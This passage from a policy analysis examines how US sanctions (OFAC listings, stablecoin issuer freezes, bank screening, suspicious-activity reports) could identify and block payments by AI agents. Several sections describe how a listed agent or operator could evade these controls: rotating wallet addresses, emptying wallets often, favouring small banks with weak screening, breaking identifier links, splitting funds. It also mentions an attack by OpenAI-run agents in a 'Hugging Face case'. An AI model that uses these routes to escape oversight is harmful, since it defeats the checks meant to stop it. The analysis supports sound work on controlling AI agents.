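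The order also covers only cyber activities. If an agent did serious harm in another way, such as by helping a customer make a weapon, OFAC would need a different sanctions programme that fits the conduct, or the president would have to declare a new emergency.

### Listing the agent as one of its operator's details

OFAC can publish an agent's wallet address without treating the agent as a person. Some entries on the SDN list already include wallet addresses. On the day it removed Tornado Cash, OFAC (2025) kept the service's co-founder Roman Semenov on the list, with eight Ethereum addresses, four email addresses and a passport number. It dropped the cyber programme as a ground for listing him but kept the North Korea programme.

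The old Tornado Cash entry also consisted mostly of Ethereum addresses. Semenov's entry has a stronger legal basis because his addresses are listed under the name of a person, whom OFAC has the power to designate. It remained in place after the litigation. Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change* notes that the Fifth Circuit's decision didn't directly concern his listing or those of two other mixers, Blender.io and Sinbad.io.

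OFAC could do the same with an agent by designating its foreign operator and adding the agent's wallet address, or another identifier, to the operator's entry. An American firm that saw a payment to or from that address would then know it might be dealing with a blocked party. For agents with a known foreign operator, this looks like the best option under present law. It wouldn't work for the Texas company's agent or for one with no known operator, because OFAC would have no designated person to attach the address to.

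### A new law for domestic and ownerless agents

OFAC would probably need a new law to list the Texas company's agent. Willett acknowledged the "real-world downsides" of leaving uncontrollable technology outside the sanctions power, but said that updating the act was Congress's job. Congress would have to drop the requirement of a foreign threat and let the government act against a system regardless of who owns it, or whether anyone does. It would also have to decide what happens to an American operator's money while the agent is on the list. That question doesn't arise under the AI Kill Switch Act, which doesn't affect the operator's money. FinCEN has a separate power over classes of transactions that raise money-laundering concerns, but that power is also mainly for use against foreign finance.

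A new law could also face constitutional challenges. The Tornado Cash users also claimed that the sanctions violated their rights to free speech and due process. They lost on both claims in the trial court and did not appeal them, so the Fifth Circuit never considered either. Rewriting the definition of property would not remove a constitutional objection, and an American operator would have good reason to raise one.

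### Who answers for an agent's payment?

Once an address is on the list, someone is responsible for payments sent to it. Suppose the Ohio furniture importer gives its purchasing agent a wallet of stablecoins, and the agent pays a supplier whose address OFAC has listed. As with a bank transfer, the importer can be liable even though nobody there saw the payment. But a wallet company and the stablecoin's issuer also took part in the payment, and OFAC has to decide whether to pursue them.

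In *So Your AI Agent Sent Stablecoin to an Iranian Wallet*, Enzer, Fletcher and three other lawyers at Cahill Gordon & Reindel (2026) expect officials to look at who controlled the payment, who knew about it and who benefited from it. They break control down into who funded the wallet, who set the agent's permissions, who controlled the step at which the payment was signed, and who could have blocked it. Knowledge includes information a firm could have had, such as a warning from a company that traces suspicious wallets.

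The importer would be the first to face liability because it funded the wallet, set the spending limit and wanted the goods. The wallet company's exposure depends on whether it holds the keys or signs payments for customers, since it could then have checked the supplier's address and stopped the transfer. The issuer is exposed if it can freeze its coins. A DAO or founder with control over the smart contract that carries the payment may also be exposed, but the risk is lower if nobody can change the contract, which is close to the distinction the Fifth Circuit drew.

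This test is the lawyers' forecast of how officials will use their discretion. It does not appear in the act, and they made it before OFAC's first enforcement action over an agent's payment. They also find it difficult to treat software as an agent in the traditional legal sense, because such an agent has to consent to act for someone else. They think the authorities will largely ignore this problem and look at the people and companies involved, which seems right, since a fine can't deter software.

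An operator who deliberately avoids finding out whom its agent is paying risks prison as well as a fine. A wilful violation of the act carries a sentence of up to 20 years, and Enzer and colleagues warn that prosecutors could treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Their example is a company that knows its agent deals with poorly vetted parties but avoids screening them. They recommend checking addresses before a payment is final and programming the agent to pause and ask a person when something looks suspicious.

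Payments from a listed agent create a different problem, because anyone can send coins to a blockchain address without the recipient's consent. Willett observed that the Tornado Cash sanctions could make people liable for transfers they hadn't asked for or even noticed. A listed agent could send a few cents to thousands of American businesses, each of which might then have to block and report the payment. The control test would help these businesses if OFAC applied it sensibly, since they could not have stopped the payments.

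If an agent has no known operator, nobody is at the top of the lawyers' list, and the main targets for regulation become the firms that can still stop its payments, particularly stablecoin issuers. Issuers can act quickly and on a large scale. In 2026 Tether, which issues the stablecoin USDT, worked with American law enforcement to freeze about $344 million in two wallets linked to Iran's central bank. OFAC added the addresses to the bank's entry only afterwards.

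### The proposed duties for stablecoin issuers

The GENIUS Act of July 2025 requires issuers of payment stablecoins to have a sanctions compliance programme. In April 2026 FinCEN and OFAC proposed a joint rule to implement the requirement. Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Proposes Anti-Money Laundering And Sanctions Compliance Rules* (2026) calls this the first time that federal law has explicitly required American firms to have such a programme. Banks face no equivalent requirement. According to Business Law Today's *From Money Transmitters to PPSIs* (2026), an issuer could also be penalised for lacking part of the programme even if no listed party had ever used its coins.

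The proposal matters for AI agents because it covers coins after the issuer has sold them. An issuer normally deals directly with only some of the people who use its coin. The rest get theirs from one another or from exchanges, in what regulators call the secondary market. Under the proposal, issuers would need the technical ability to block, freeze and reject transactions in that market too. If one agent received stablecoins from another, the issuer would have to be able to freeze those coins even though neither agent was its customer.

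However, the issuer wouldn't have to know whose coins they were. The proposed duties to check customers and report suspicious activity generally stop at the issuer's direct customers. In June 2026, FinCEN and the banking agencies took the same approach in a separate proposal on customer identification. Sanneh (2026) reported in *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers* that they provisionally rejected a duty to check every holder because they thought it unfeasible. An issuer could therefore freeze an agent's wallet once somebody gave it the address, but it would have no general duty to find out whether the wallet belonged to an agent.

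The proposed freezing duty also extends beyond sanctions. Issuers would have to be able to stop transactions that break federal or state law and carry out any lawful order. The duty could therefore apply to the Texas company's agent, which the emergency powers act does not cover, if a court or agency had another legal basis for ordering the freeze.

The rule was not final in early November 2026. The public had until 9 June to comment, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Announces Proposed Rule to Implement the GENIUS Act's Requirements* (2026). On 21 October the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, finalised its own GENIUS Act rule, which takes effect on 18 January 2027. That rule left sanctions and money-laundering duties to a separate rulemaking, as National Law Review's *OCC Issues Final GENIUS Act Rule* reported. Mayer Brown's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS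 Act Rulemaking* (2026), dated 5 November, still described the FinCEN and OFAC standards as proposed. Even so, Subject to Inquiry's *OFAC Details Sanctions Compliance Expectations for the Stablecoin Industry* (2026) advises issuers that the proposal describes what OFAC already expects of them, whether or not it adopts the rule.

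## What would a bank match a payment against?

If OFAC designates a foreign operator and publishes details of its AI agent, a bank can refuse the agent's payments only when a detail in the payment matches one on the list. For people and companies, that detail is usually a name.

### How name matching works

To catch variant spellings, most screening software scores how similar two names are and raises an alert when the score reaches a threshold.

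OFAC's free search tool works this way. According to OFAC's *Sanctions List Search Tool*, its methods include Jaro-Winkler, which measures how far two names share the same letters in the same order, and Soundex, which compares how they sound. Salv, a company that sells screening software, gives the example of Rafiq and Rafik. Four of the five letters match, so the basic Jaro score is the average of 4/5 for the first name, 4/5 for the second and 1 for the order of the matching letters, or about 0.87. Winkler's addition closes a tenth of the gap between the Jaro score and 1 for each shared opening letter, up to four, which raises this pair's score to 0.92. Soundex gives both names the same code, R120. Salv's software uses both methods and scores the pair at 0.9232.

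Each bank has to choose its own threshold. A low one catches more spellings of a listed name but also flags more innocent customers. OFAC (2014) declines to recommend a figure because the facts of each search differ. Most customers of one commercial product set it at 80 percent, according to Thomson Reuters' *DPS Search Engine*. OpenSanctions' *Tuning the matching algorithm* gives a default of 0.7 for its own software. These figures aren't directly comparable because each product calculates its scores differently.

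How easily an employee can resolve an alert depends on the entry's secondary identifiers, which are the details other than the name. OFAC's *Counter Narcotics Designations; Russia-related Designations Removals* (2026) gives a London address, a founding date and a British company number for Cucumber Sweet Waves Ltd, so an employee could quickly clear up a false match with that company. The entry for Ogui Fletes, a Mexican transport business that OFAC listed on the same day, has little more than a town and a line of business.

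Software can do part of this work. OpenSanctions has a matching method that imitates OFAC's tool and can lower a match's score if the country, birth date, gender or tax number differs. A person still has to decide the close cases.

### Ships, aircraft and wallets

Sanctions lists also identify things, such as ships. In July 2026 OFAC added 178 people and entities to the SDN list and identified 28 vessels as blocked property, according to Hughes Hubbard's *Sanctions in a Snap* (2026). Owners can rename a ship, register it under another flag or sell it to a shell company. But its International Maritime Organization number stays with the hull until the ship is scrapped, so OFAC includes that number in the ship's entry.

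Similarly, the registration on an aircraft's tail changes if the owner registers it in another country, but the manufacturer's serial number doesn't. OFAC unblocked two listed aircraft in August 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Treasury Patches Sanctions List Spelling Goofs*.

These numbers are hard to evade, but they seldom appear in an ordinary bank transfer. A bank is more likely to find a ship's number in the invoices and shipping documents it receives when it finances a trade. If the Ohio importer simply pays the Vietnamese manufacturer's bill, the payment order doesn't identify the ship that carried the furniture.

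A cryptocurrency address is part of the payment itself, but its owner can replace it in seconds. According to the law firm Akin Gump, OFAC first listed such addresses on 28 November 2018, in the entries for two men in Iran who had converted bitcoin into rials for hackers. LexBlog (2018) compared the addresses to birth dates and street addresses, which also help compliance officers recognise a listed person. It acknowledged that the men might stop using the addresses, but said exchanges could still use them to find related ones.

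Name scoring doesn't work on wallet addresses, because two addresses that differ by one character are unrelated, whereas Rafiq and Rafik may well be the same man. OFAC's search tool therefore returns only exact matches for addresses, according to *Financial Intelligence*, its page of answers on virtual currency. OFAC also warns that its address listings are unlikely to be exhaustive. If a firm holds money in a wallet that it believes belongs to a listed person, it should block the money and report it even if OFAC has never published the address.

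### The ISIS-K addresses

On 1 July 2026 OFAC added 134 cryptocurrency addresses to its existing sanctions entry for ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State. A shipowners' union reprinted the entry before and after the change in its *US Treasury Report Week 27 of 2026* (2026). The old version listed two countries, Afghanistan and Pakistan, and eleven other names for the group, but nothing that a computer could match exactly against a payment. The new one includes 131 addresses on the Tron blockchain and three for Monero, a currency designed to hide who pays whom.

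Tether, the stablecoin issuer, froze the balances on all 131 Tron addresses, according to the cryptocurrency news site Unchained. The other three addresses are for Monero, which has no issuer, so nobody could freeze them. Matching is also harder on Monero, because its public ledger doesn't show a recipient's published address. An exchange could still refuse to send a customer's Monero to a listed address, since the customer would have to enter that address.

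The 134 addresses had moved just over $2 million in total, or about $15,000 each on average, according to TRM Labs' *OFAC Sanctions 134 ISKP Cryptocurrency Addresses Tied to USD 2 Million*. TRM, which sells blockchain tracing, had followed the group's finances since 2022 and reports that the group's fund-raising has since spread across more subgroups. Investigators had to find all these addresses for a group of people moving fairly small sums, and an AI agent could create as many in less than a minute.

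### Which identifier would suit an agent?

These cases suggest that a useful identifier is hard to change, appears in the payment record and belongs to only one target. A ship's hull number is very hard to change and belongs to only one ship, but it seldom appears in payment records. A wallet address usually does appear there, but it is easy to change.

The table compares six ways of identifying an AI agent, using the same tests for each. A deployment here means one operator's set-up of a model, with its own instructions, tools and accounts. A running copy is a single session of that set-up.

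| Identifier | Cost of changing it | In payment records now? | Belongs to one target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model name | Low | No | No, many operators share a model |
| Deployment | Low | Rarely | Yes |
| Running copy | Almost none | No | Yes, while it runs |
| Cryptographic key | Almost none, unless permissions depend on it | In some new payment systems | Usually, but operators can share or lose keys |
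| Wallet address | Almost none before listing; perhaps the balance afterwards | Yes, on most blockchains | Often, but several agents can share a wallet |
| Operator's name | Moderate | Yes | No, it covers all the operator's business |

The model's name is the worst choice. If a bank refused every payment by an agent built on a popular OpenAI model, it would block a huge number of harmless customers. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *IDs for AI Systems* that the name is also easy to fake, because an attacker's software can send any name.

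Chan and colleagues propose identifying each running copy of an AI system, which they call an instance. The simplest example they give is one user's chat session. The company that runs the model for its users, such as OpenAI, would give each instance an identifier with one part for the AI system and one for the session. It could attach information to the identifier, such as safety documents or past incidents. They compare the identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which an inspector can use to look up that aircraft's maintenance history.

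The comparison with aircraft works better for investigating an incident than for a sanctions list. An aircraft may fly for thirty years, but an operator can close a session and open another. An instance might have ended months before OFAC published its identifier.

Chan and colleagues partly address this by linking identifiers. If an agent starts ten others to divide up a task, each new identifier would lead back to the first agent's. A session would also keep its identifier when a user reloads it, and a modified system would be linked to the one it came from. These links could help a bank extend a block on an agent to its copies, much as the 50 percent rule extends a block on a listed person to their companies. But a user could avoid the link by pasting the old session's contents into a new one. Companies could look for such copying by comparing what a user puts into different sessions,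 but Chan and colleagues would reserve this monitoring for high-stakes uses.

Agents that operators run on their own computers are a bigger gap. No outside company can issue the identifier, and Chan and colleagues leave the details to future work. They would model a solution on Let's Encrypt, a free service that automatically gives websites the certificates browsers use to check them. A similar service could make it easy for honest operators to identify their agents, but a dishonest operator could request a new identifier whenever the old one appeared on a list.

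A cryptographic key prevents forgery. The agent signs a message with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An impostor who knows only the public key can't produce a valid signature. But keys can be stolen, as *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns, and a bank that found an exact match on a stolen key would identify the wrong agent. Generating a new key is also free. Abandoning a key is a loss only if something valuable depends on it, such as a spending allowance, a record of good conduct or a place on a register of permitted agents.

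A wallet address is somewhat hard for an agent to abandon, because its money is held there. If a stablecoin issuer freezes a wallet with $50,000 in it, the agent can open another but can't take the $50,000 along. An agent that empties its wallet every hour would lose very little, though. Blocking an address can also block harmless agents, since an operator may pay for ten agents from one wallet and only one of them may be dangerous.

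The operator's name is the only candidate that banks already check on nearly every payment. Changing it takes more effort than changing a key, because the operator has to form a company, open an account and pass the bank's know-your-customer checks. So the name is probably the best thing to match against in an ordinary bank transfer, even though it describes the agent least precisely. Blocking payments by name would also stop the operator from paying its staff and rent.

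### What payment messages can carry

Banks now send most international payment instructions in a format called ISO 20022. It has fields for the names, addresses and account numbers of the payer and the recipient, and for codes that identify a company. It can also name an "ultimate" payer, on whose behalf someone else is paying. None of the standard fields is meant for an AI agent. (The format does use the word "agent", but for a bank.)

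An operator could write its agent's identifier in a payment's message to the recipient. Banks can search that text, but the sender decides what it says, and a listed agent would leave it blank. A card payment shows only the operator's card.

The operator's bank could identify each agent by giving it its own account or card number. Existing payment messages already carry those numbers, so no one would have to change the format. The bank could then stop one agent's payments without blocking the operator's others. But other banks would not know that the number belonged to an agent, and the operator could move the agent to an account elsewhere.

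*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) describes this as the difference between a local identifier, which is valid only within one organisation's system, and a global one, which works anywhere on the internet. A designation list that thousands of banks check needs global identifiers. Wallet addresses meet that need within their own blockchain. Account numbers could also go on a public list, but each would identify only one account at one bank.

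*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agents' commerce, describes several new payment systems designed for agents. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, is the closest to what a list would need. As the survey describes it, ERC-8004 would verify an agent's identity, let someone revoke its permissions and allow a smart contract to treat agents' payments differently from people's. In early 2026 it was still a draft with little use. By then, the Machine Payments Protocol, which the payment company Stripe developed with the blockchain company Tempo, was already handling live payments, and the x402 standard had early users. The main purpose of these two systems is to let software pay for a service quickly.

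A simpler option would be to mark a payment as involving an AI agent without identifying which one. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) covers both this kind of mark and identifiers for particular agents, and suggests that purchases may warrant one or the other. The mark would let a bank check agents' payments more closely or set lower limits on them, but it would not distinguish a listed agent from any other.

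Chan and colleagues think financial firms could ask for an agent's identifier when it makes a large transaction. They would still let agents without identifiers use most services, perhaps with limits on how often. This approach is sensible for an experiment, but it would undermine a blocklist, because a listed agent could operate without an identifier. To prevent this, a bank would have to refuse unidentified agents, which would require a way to tell them from people.

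### How many alerts would be right?

Screening software that rarely flags the wrong payment can still raise mostly false alerts if listed agents make few of the payments. Suppose banks screen 10 million payments, of which listed agents make 1,000. If the software catches 95 percent of those, it raises 950 true alerts. If it also wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other 9,999,000 payments, it raises 9,999 false alerts. Only about 9 percent of all the alerts would then be correct.

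The result depends heavily on the false-positive rate:

| Innocent payments wrongly flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 950 | 99,990 | 0.9 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 950 | 9,999 | 9 percent |
| 0.01 percent | 950 | about 1,000 | 49 percent |
| 0.001 percent | 950 | about 100 | 90 percent |

If an employee needs ten minutes to review each alert, the work would take about 1,800 hours at the 0.1 percent rate and about 175 hours at the 0.001 percent rate. Listed agents could also be much rarer than this example assumes. If they made only 100 of the payments, fewer than one alert in a hundred would be right at the 0.1 percent rate.

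An exact identifier could take banks to the bottom row of the table or beyond it. Two wallet addresses almost never match by accident, so most of the remaining errors would come from stolen keys, shared wallets and mistakes in the list. OFAC (2026) reported in a February notice that it had updated a batch of names in June 2025, partly to correct minor errors. Approximate matching can often find a name despite a misspelling, but one wrong character in a wallet address would leave the real wallet off the list.

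The table also assumes that the bank detects 95 percent of forbidden payments, which is too high for exact matching if agents change addresses. Suppose they move to new addresses after OFAC lists the old ones, and 800 of their 1,000 payments come from the new addresses. Exact matching can then catch at most the 200 payments from listed addresses. If it catches all 200 and raises ten false alerts, about 95 percent of its alerts are right, but four-fifths of the forbidden payments still go through. A bank that judged its system only by how often its alerts were right would think it was working very well.

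## How quickly does a designation take effect?

A designation can stop an AI agent only if banks act on it before the operator moves the money or switches to a new address. A US designation binds everyone under US jurisdiction as soon as OFAC publishes it, so a bank that pays the listed party an hour later breaks the law. In practice, publication is delayed while investigators work out who was responsible and OFAC prepares a legal case. There is a further delay after publication while each bank loads the new list, compares it with its existing customers and deals with the alerts.

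### Finding the agent and preparing the case

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to link it to its own agents, even though they had been running on OpenAI's machines. An outside investigator without access to those machines would probably need longer.

OFAC must then gather evidence that the target meets the criteria of a sanctions programme. Outsiders cannot easily tell how long this takes. TRM Labs had followed ISIS-K's finances for about four years before OFAC published the group's cryptocurrency addresses, but that is a poor measure of the legal work because some of the addresses may have been new and OFAC may have held others back while investigators watched them. Adding an address to a listed operator's entry should take less work than listing a new operator.

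Publication can also take a few days. In Britain, a listing can come into force before it appears on the list that firms use. The Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises British financial firms, said in a penalty decision (*Final Notice*, 2024) that the sanctions office aimed to add new names within one working day and make other amendments within three. A new wallet address for a listed operator would presumably count as an amendment, so it could take longer to appear than a new name, even though wallet addresses change faster than any other detail on the list.

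Countries also have to put UN listings into effect, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, expects them to do so "without delay", ideally within hours. In Sweden, UN listings take effect through EU regulations, which take time to pass. Since January 2024, Sweden's financial supervisor, Finansinspektionen, has therefore ordered interim freezes that last until the EU acts, according to its *In-depth analysis of banks’ systems for sanctions screening* (2024). Without such a measure, an operator on the UN list could have its accounts frozen in one country and still have time to empty its accounts in another.

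### Loading the new list

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, governments listed far more people than usual, and many firms found that they were slow to update their sanctions lists. The FCA assessed more than 90 firms, and its *Sanctions systems and controls* (2023) reported that some did not monitor how quickly they updated their lists. By May 2026 the FCA had assessed more than 150. About two-thirds of the firms in its proactive work said they loaded updates within one day of notification, according to the FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026).

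Eight of 17 firms in Finland told the financial supervisor, FIN-FSA, that they updated their lists within 24 hours, according to its *Thematic review concerning sanctions screening* (2026). FIN-FSA considers even that delay risky. EU sanctions bind firms from the moment the Official Journal publishes them, and a listed party is most likely to move its money just after the announcement. The FCA has received reports of customers doing this.

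Banks may also add a target's name to their filters before its other identifiers. One British wholesale bank processed payments that mentioned ships linked to a listed person, because it had not yet added the ships' details. The filters also missed ships' names that appeared without the expected prefix. A bank could easily miss the identifier of an operator's AI agent in the same way, even while correctly screening for the operator's name.

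### Checking customers again

Loading a new list has no effect on an existing customer until the bank checks that customer against it. In the FCA's proactive work, 76 percent of firms screened names daily. Of the firms that screened payments, nearly 60 percent did so in real time.

Starling, a British app-based bank, was much slower. It compared its customers with the British list only once every 14 days, an interval it had kept from when it was smaller. Because of a wrong setting, it also checked individual customers against only 39 of the 3,088 listed people, those with British citizenship or residence. The fault lasted from July 2017 to January 2023, when a review found that the system had raised no sanctions alerts about individual customers for seven months. At least one listed person had opened an account.

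After correcting the setting, Starling took two weeks to recheck its 3.5 million customers, which produced about 48,000 alerts. At ten minutes each, reviewing those alerts would take four people about a year. A routine update would produce far fewer, since the bank would only have to compare its customers with the new names. Starling also reviewed nearly 4 million old payments, which produced almost 800,000 alerts and took until September 2024.

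That month the FCA fined Starling £28,959,426 for its screening failures and for opening accounts for high-risk customers after it had agreed not to. Therese Chambers, one of the FCA's heads of enforcement, called Starling's sanctions controls "shockingly lax". Starling now screens its customers daily.

### Acting on an alert

Banks normally hold a payment that raises an alert, so a slow review mostly harms the customer. An alert about an existing customer is more dangerous because the account may stay open while an employee investigates. About 44 percent of firms told the FCA that they resolved name alerts within one working day on average, but over a quarter took three to five days.

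At one retail bank, the software correctly raised alerts about a newly listed customer, but the bank still released transactions before anyone restricted the account. The bank relied partly on manual work, which failed when few staff were on duty. An AI agent can keep making payments at night and over a holiday weekend, when a bank that depends on its staff is slowest to act.

Another bank had identified a customer whose assets it had to freeze, but a debit card payment still went through because staff had put a marker on the account without cancelling the card. An agent that pays with its operator's card could still make payments if the operator's bank made the same mistake.

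Banks have 10 business days after freezing property to report it to OFAC, so OFAC may wait two weeks to learn which bank holds an agent's money. By then the operator may have emptied related accounts that the bank's records would have revealed. British firms took an average of 116 days in 2025 to report a suspected breach after identifying it.

### When the software misses the target

Loading a list quickly makes no difference if a bank's software can't recognise the listed party. In 2024 Finansinspektionen gave 19 banks a test file of 5,000 names from the UN and EU lists. It measured how many names the banks' systems caught when the spelling matched the list and when it had been altered.

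| Average share caught | Spelling as listed | Altered spelling |
|---|---|---|
| Customer screening | 86.3 percent | 63.9 percent |
| Payment screening | 96.1 percent | 88.4 percent |

Results varied widely around the averages. The median system for customer screening caught 99.3 percent of the names as listed, and the weakest caught only 5 percent of the altered names. Four of the banks with the poorest results used the same system, and they objected that it couldn't read the test file's structure. Larger banks generally did better, so an operator looking for a gap in screening would have a better chance at a small bank.

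Finansinspektionen also tested whether payment screening could recognise codes. Every bank has an international identifier code, and the sanctions lists give the codes of some listed banks. The average system caught 72.2 percent of the seven codes in the test, and three systems caught none. A code should be easier to match than a name because there is only one way to write it. The systems that caught none were presumably not comparing codes with the list at all. (Some of the seven banks are outside the SWIFT network, so an accidental payment to them is less likely than the result suggests.)

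This is a problem for listing agents by an exact identifier, which would work only at banks that had set up their software to look for it. Some banks have failed to do that even for a code that has long been part of international payments.

The FCA ran its own tests and found related faults. Some systems ignored names containing digits by default. Others had a character limit, so a long name could fail without raising an alert. An Ethereum address has 42 characters, many of them digits, so a bank that put one in the name field could have both problems.

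A separate list of AI agents might also get less attention than the main sanctions lists. FIN-FSA found that eight of the 17 Finnish firms detected names on Finland's own asset-freezing list poorly or not at all. The test used only nine names from that list, so the exact results mean little, but some firms had clearly neglected the list.

### An agent that pays every ten seconds

An AI agent that buys data and computing power in small amounts might make a payment every ten seconds. If OFAC designates the agent's operator and the bank loads the new list a day later, the agent can make 8,640 prohibited payments in the meantime.

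The table applies the same rate to the delays described above.

| Cause of delay | Length | Payments in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution, as in the Hugging Face case | 7 days | 60,480 |
| Preparing the legal case | Unknown | Unknown |
| Loading the new list | 1 day | 8,640 |
| Waiting for the next customer check, at Starling's old interval | Up to 14 days | Up to 120,960 |
| Resolving an alert at a slower firm, if the account stays open | 3 to 5 days | 25,920 to 43,200 |

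The total wait can be shorter than the sum of these delays. If a bank screens payments in real time and can recognise the agent's payments, it can stop the next one as soon as it has loaded the list, without waiting to check all its customers.

Counting payments also overstates the problem in one respect, because an operator who wants to rescue their money needs only one transfer, which a person could make within minutes of the announcement. The agent's speed matters more if the ban is meant to stop it from buying things, because each payment that gets through may buy it more computing time.

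The bank's possible penalty grows with each payment. At $377,700 per violation, the maximum for a day's payments would be about $3.3 billion, though OFAC would be very unlikely to ask for that much. Between 2016 and 2021, Tango Card sent 27,720 gift cards and debit cards to people in places under sanctions because it didn't check their locations well enough. Its maximum penalty was $9.2 billion, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, but it settled for $116,048.60, or about $4 a card. Tango Card had reported itself and cooperated, and the cards were worth less than $400,000 in total.

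### Instant payments

Banks already have to screen payments that people expect to arrive within seconds. In guidance published in September 2022, OFAC told each bank to decide "whether and how" to screen these instant payments according to its own risks. According to a lawyers' summary of the guidance on Mondaq, a bank could very rarely justify not screening at all.

OFAC considers instant payments between accounts at US banks less risky than payments abroad, because American supervisors examine those banks and the banks must check their customers. It also sees less risk in payments that fit a customer's past behaviour, if the bank has already vetted it. This is sensible for people, but an AI agent that makes thousands of similar payments a day would quickly establish a pattern. If OFAC then listed the agent's operator, the next payment would still fit that pattern.

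For doubtful cases, OFAC recommends "exception processing", which means taking a payment out of the automatic stream so that someone can investigate. It also encourages designers of payment systems to build in sanctions controls from the start. A system that allows exceptions can process most payments quickly and delay only the few that raise an alert. This would suit AI agents well if most alerts were accurate.

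The EU has since adopted a firmer rule in a 2024 regulation, which requires providers of instant transfers to check their customers immediately after any new listing or amendment takes effect, and at least once every calendar day, as FIN-FSA explains. A bank that followed the rule would cut the one-day delay in the example to the time it takes to compare its customers with the new entries. However, the check covers only customers, so it would find a listed operator but not a separately listed agent that used the operator's account.

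### Searches and recalls without a designation

American authorities can also look for money or stop it without putting anyone on a sanctions list. Under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, investigators can ask financial firms across the country whether they have dealt with a suspect. According to a fact sheet from FinCEN (2025), the agency posts approved requests on a secure portal every two weeks. Firms then have two weeks to search for accounts from the past 12 months and other transactions from the past six months, and they reply only if they find a match.

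A request could therefore take almost a month from approval to the last answer. In a money-laundering case, investigators must first certify that the matter is significant and that they could not find the information by ordinary methods, according to a FinCEN statement from December 2025. Section 314(a) gives them only leads, so they still need a subpoena or another legal order to get a bank's documents. The search doesn't freeze anything.

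FinCEN had processed 8,125 of these requests by 2 September 2025. The total had reached 9,091 by 23 June 2026, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Terrorism and money laundering aggregates published* (2026), an increase of about 100 a month. The searches could help OFAC prepare a designation by finding an operator's bank accounts that investigators didn't know about, but they are much too slow to stop an agent that is already spending money.

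The FBI has a faster process for fraud victims, called the Financial Fraud Kill Chain. According to the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*, the victim asks their bank to recall the transfer and files a complaint with the FBI. If the case qualifies, an FBI team sends the details to a known contact at the receiving bank and asks the bank to freeze the account. If the money has gone abroad, the team works with foreign police and with FinCEN's Rapid Response Program. Through that programme, FinCEN shares financial intelligence with its counterparts in other countries, according to its *Year in Review for FY 2025*.

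In 2025 the FBI used the process in 3,900 cases, in which criminals had tried to steal about $1.16 billion. Banks froze $679 million of it, or 58 percent, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The rate was 61 percent for transfers within the United States and works out at about 52 percent for transfers abroad. Some of the frozen money may never have gone back to the victims.

They also leave out every fraud for which the FBI didn't start the process. Americans lost more than $17.7 billion to online fraud in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. The frozen money is less than 4 percent of that, though many victims paid in ways that this process may not cover.

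The process is still the best evidence that authorities can sometimes catch a payment after it has left the bank. It avoids much of the delay in a designation because the FBI starts with a particular transfer and account number and contacts the bank that has the money, so no other bank has to load or search anything. If the thief has already moved the money to a second bank, in the United States or abroad, the FBI can ask that bank to freeze it.

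An AI agent could make this harder by spreading the money across many accounts. The FBI reports that criminals who take over someone's account may already send 50 or more transfers at once to accounts at several banks. The process also depends on a victim noticing the loss and complaining. There will probably be a victim if an agent steals money, but nobody has a reason to ask for the payment back if the agent uses its operator's money to buy computing power from a willing supplier.

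### Checking the list at settlement

Much of the delay after publication comes from each bank keeping its own copy of the list. A payment system could instead check one shared copy at settlement, when the money changes hands. *Compliance-Aware Agentic Payments on Stablecoin Rails* (See and Tan, 2026) describes a demonstration of this for AI agents. See and Tan work for Singapore's central bank and the country's media and technology regulator, but the paper gives their own views.

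In one design, a buyer's agent signs an authorisation to pay in stablecoins, using a method modelled on x402. A second agent, which handles compliance, submits the authorisation to a smart contract instead of sending the coins directly. The contract applies two rules, one on sanctions and one on where the buyer's money came from. It returns pass, fail or pending and records the result on the blockchain.

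See and Tan demonstrate two payments. The first passes both checks and settles immediately. The second is large enough that the buyer must show the source of its funds, so the result is pending. The compliance agent proposes splitting the payment. The part that meets the conditions goes through, and a contract holds the rest in escrow until the buyer provides the evidence.

Once the shared list contained the address of the agent that pays every ten seconds, the agent's next payment would fail. The delay would be at most ten seconds, compared with a day or more at many banks. The source-of-funds check would probably never affect this agent, because its payments are too small to reach the threshold, but the sanctions check would apply to each of them.

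Attribution and legal preparation would take as long as before. Someone would also have to add the address to the shared list promptly and correctly, since any mistake would take effect everywhere at once.

See and Tan don't measure their system's speed or error rate, and neither of their examples shows a listed party trying to pay. If a failed check left the coins in the buyer's wallet, the system would reject a payment that American law requires it to block. An escrow contract could perhaps hold the coins until OFAC granted a licence, but See and Tan use escrow only when evidence is missing.

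An agent could also avoid the check by sending its coins directly to the seller. To prevent this, the issuer would have to build the check into the coin, so that every transfer required it. See and Tan mention existing token standards that put identity and permission checks into the transfer. A listed operator could still get around the check by opening a new wallet, unless the coin moved only between wallets whose owners had identified themselves.

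## Would suspicious-activity reports reveal an agent that is not yet listed?

A sanctions list would stop only agents already identified, even if every bank checked it within seconds. Suspicious-activity reports could reveal others, because banks must report suspicious behaviour whether or not the customer is listed.

### From an alert to the database

A bank's monitoring software checks every account against rules, such as one that would flag the Ohio importer's money from six strangers. An employee compares the alert with what the bank knows about the customer, and either clears it or investigates further. Most alerts are cleared at this stage. *Getting to Effectiveness* reports the results of a survey of 19 members of the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks. In 2017, those banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious-activity reports,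 or one for every 25 alerts.

An agent that pays every ten seconds can make 259,200 payments in the 30 days that a bank has to file its report. If the activity continues, the bank may follow FinCEN's suggested timetable, under which a second report is due 150 days after detection. By then the agent could have made about 1.3 million payments.

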